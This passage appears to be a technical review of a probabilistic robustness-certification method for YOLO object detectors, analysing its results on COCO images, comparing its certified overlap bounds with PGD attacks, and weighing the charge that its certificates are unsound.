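Suppose typical outputs are 9 to 11 units apart, so C = 9/2 = 4.5. A suspect whose distances also range from 9 to 11 looks like an ordinary output, and its estimate is 0. A suspect at distances of 20 to 22 has an estimate of (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1. The method then removes from the range all outputs within 1.1 of the suspect and repeats the NMS check.

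The network may still produce outputs in the removed region, but we can be highly confident that it does so for at most 1% of noise draws. Adding the 1% that may fall outside the original range gives the 2% in the certificate. Each further round would increase this percentage, so Liu and colleagues use only one. That round raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and ε.

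If the estimate is close to zero, or the object still fails the check after the last round, the method returns "unsafe". This verdict comes without an altered image to check, so it is closer to other verifiers' "unknown" than to a counterexample.

### Results on 527 objects

Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 random COCO images with 527 objects, at ε = 1/255 and 2/255. Each certificate used 37,000 noisy copies in total, since the third part reuses samples from the first. To check the certificates, they ran each detector on a further million noisy copies.

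The table gives results at τ = 0.5 for the larger version of each model (for YOLOv3, the standard one). The two columns of certificates follow from the published percentages.

| Detector | ε | Objects that passed the check | Of these, certified | Certified but failed the check | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 358 | 2 | 109 s |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 365 | 313 | 0 | 105 s |
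| YOLOv5 | 1/255 | 387 | 367 | 1 | 132 s |
| YOLOv5 | 2/255 | 372 | 337 | 1 | 128 s |
| YOLOv8 | 1/255 | 385 | 366 | 0 | 132 s |
| YOLOv8 | 2/255 | 370 | 332 | 1 | 129 s |
| YOLO11 | 1/255 | 390 | 370 | 4 | 147 s |
| YOLO11 | 2/255 | 379 | 323 | 2 | 142 s |

Across all eight models and both values of ε, the method issued about 5,500 certificates, and 32 of them (0.6%) went to objects that failed the check. Liu and colleagues don't state how many misses in a million draws count as failure. If one miss is enough, all 32 certificates could still be true, because each allows misses in up to 2% of draws. The method withheld certificates from 3% to 15% of the objects that passed.

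About a quarter of the objects failed the check even with the best detector. YOLO11 had probably missed most of these on the clean photographs, since doubling the noise increased the number of failures only from 137 to 148.

The noise is faint, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 grey levels at ε = 2/255, compared with about 20 for the mildest Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmarks. Liu and colleagues avoided larger values of ε because failures then appeared within very few samples, leaving little difference between the methods they were comparing.

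They also tried the method on 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise bounds below one grey level. Every object it certified passed the check, and the mean time was 32 seconds.

A change to the NMS step adapts the method to other errors. For invented objects, Liu and colleagues tested YOLO11 on ten images with uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and all the certificates held. But the samples were tiny. The method certified a reported 92.31% of robust detections, which would fit 12 out of 13. They also describe a version for wrong labels but report no test of it. As written, it treats any box that overlaps an object of another class by at least τ as an error, so a correct box around a rider could count as a mislabelled horse.

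### The same guarantee from 194 images

A much simpler test supports the same statement about an object. Run the complete detector, including NMS, on random noisy copies and count how often it finds the object. If it missed the object in more than 2% of draws, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be below

$$0.98^{194} \approx 0.0199$$

So 194 successes without a miss give 98% confidence that the miss rate is at most 2%. With 37,000 successes and no misses, the limit falls to about 0.01% at the same confidence.

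Liu and colleagues calculate that plain sampling needs over 11 million images. Their formula sets limits for all 25,200 candidate boxes at once. A certificate for one object doesn't need those limits, because it concerns a single yes-or-no outcome.

The method also checks combinations of outputs that no sampled image produced, so it can withhold a certificate from an object that passed every sampled test but came close to failing. This extra caution may be valuable, but the stated guarantee doesn't reflect it.

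### Attacks go below the certified overlap

For each object, the method also reports the lowest IoU it found possible over the estimated range. Liu and colleagues compared this value with the result of a 20-step PGD attack within the same distance bound. At τ = 0.5, the average absolute difference was 0.42 to 0.53, depending on the model and ε. Because the difference is absolute, it doesn't show which value was lower.

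The paper's other results indicate that the attack pushed some YOLOv3 boxes below their certified IoU at ε = 1/255, where the mean difference is 0.52. The method certified 360 of the 527 objects at an IoU of at least 0.5, so the average certified IoU over all objects is at least 0.34. If the attack had never pushed a box below its certified value, the average IoU under attack would be at least 0.86. But 153 objects failed the check with random noise alone. Unless the attack did less damage to these than random noise did, the average under attack could be at most about 0.85, even if every other box matched its object perfectly. If the mean difference covers only the certified objects, the same assumption would put their average IoU under attack above 1, which is impossible.

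The attack must therefore have pushed some boxes below their certified IoU, and probably many, since few real boxes match perfectly. This would be an error in a sound verifier, but Liu and colleagues' bound only has to hold for most random draws.

This also changes what a "tight" bound means. Liu and colleagues count a smaller distance to the PGD result as an improvement over plain sampling, whose distance was 0.47 to 0.62. When the bound lies above the attack result, a smaller distance means a more cautious estimate. But they also count it as an improvement when their refinement step raises the bound, which moves it further from the attack result.

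### Why random noise misses the worst case

A simple model shows how large the gap between noise and attack can be. Suppose an object's score changes by w times the sum of the changes to all n pixel values. The worst change in the ℓ∞ ball moves every value by ε in the same direction, which shifts the score by nwε. Under uniform random noise, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is only $w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. The ratio is

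$$\frac{n w \varepsilon}{w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n} = \sqrt{3 \times 1{,}228{,}800} = 1{,}920$$

Suppose that 1% of the worst shift is enough to make the object disappear. With ε = 1/255, an attacker can achieve this by lowering 12,288 of the 1,228,800 values by one grey level each. Random noise would have to produce a shift of 19.2 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, so neither a million samples nor any number that a computer could run will contain such a failure. The certificate would be correct, even though a barely visible change could make the detector miss the object.

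The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. If the score depends equally on only 1,000 pixel values, the ratio is about 55, and more than a quarter of random draws would reveal a failure that needs 1% of the worst shift. Sampling therefore works well for failures that depend on a few values and badly for failures that combine small changes to many values.

Alhussein Fawzi and co-authors derived a general version of this relation for classifiers in 2016. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat around the image, a change in a random direction has to be about √n times as long, in ℓ2 distance, as the shortest change that crosses the boundary. For a 640 × 640 colour image, √n is about 1,100. They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(n/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of n.

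The 2019 study of test error in noise, which found failures on noisy versions of most CIFAR images, used the same geometry to connect failure rates with distances. Let Gaussian noise have standard deviation σ, and let a fraction μ of the noisy copies fall beyond a flat boundary. The distance to that boundary is then

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

Ford and co-authors found that this formula predicted the distance to image classifiers' nearest errors fairly well. They concluded that we should expect small adversarial perturbations in a network that sometimes fails in noise.

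The formula gives a very short distance for Liu and colleagues' certificate. At ε = 1/255, the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.0023 per value, and its sum over many pixels is close to Gaussian. At a miss rate of 2%, a flat boundary would be 2.05 standard deviations away, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.005. Changing one pixel value by one grey level is a distance of 0.004. Even at a miss rate of one in a million, the boundary would be 0.011 away. Real detectors have curved boundaries, so these numbers show the scale and are not bounds for any particular YOLO model.

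None of this weakens the certificate for sensor noise. The guarantee also holds for any distribution from which a tester can draw independent samples, so they could use noise measured from a real camera or add random changes in brightness. Noise that is independent across pixels hardly ever brightens or darkens a whole image, so a certificate based on it doesn't cover the change in light when a cloud passes over the sun.

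### The charge of unsoundness

Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that this method scales to larger detectors than theirs, but they object that it "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They are right that the certificates are unsound if detections must hold for every image in the perturbation set, because the method can return "safe" for an object that an attack within the bound removes.

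Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is probabilistic and depends on an assumed distribution of noise. They argue that a detector which is robust to common noise with high probability is acceptable in practice, and that demanding robustness to every change often greatly reduces accuracy. Their position is reasonable for sensor noise but not for a detector that someone may want to attack.

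They also defend their approach on the grounds that exact proof is infeasible for these models. For a network with 640 × 640 colour inputs, they estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory, about ten times what their server had. They don't show the calculation, but linear bounds easily take up this much memory. One linear function of all the pixels has 1,228,800 coefficients, which take up 4.9 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million neurons would take about 4,900 GB. Plain intervals need far less memory, but in a network this deep they would almost certainly be too wide to prove anything.

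IoUCert has narrowed the gap without closing it, since its largest YOLOv3 input has only one twenty-fifth as many pixel values.

The words "even for small models" are harder to assess. For the small runway network from the Airbus study, Liu and colleagues say they replaced sampling with sound formal verification. They use linear bounds on the ReLUs to calculate a lower bound on the distance between a suspect output and the network's real outputs. They can then safely remove everything closer to the suspect output than that bound, and doing so raised the proven IoU. If they implemented this correctly, those certificates are sound.

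The printed listing for the NMS step has a gap. It sorts boxes into those that certainly have the right class and those that might, but it checks only the second group for boxes that could delete the right one. Read literally, it would skip a box that always reports "person" on a neighbouring pedestrian, which is the most likely box to delete the right one in a crowd. The paper's mathematical definition includes such boxes, so the mistake may be only in the listing.

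Liu and colleagues leave combining sampling with proof to future work, but *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers. It samples images and runs a local robustness check on each one, using either an attack or a verifier. With a sound verifier, the result for each sampled image covers every change within the bound, and the probability concerns only which images the classifier will be given. YOLO models at full resolution still lack a verifier that can carry out this local check.
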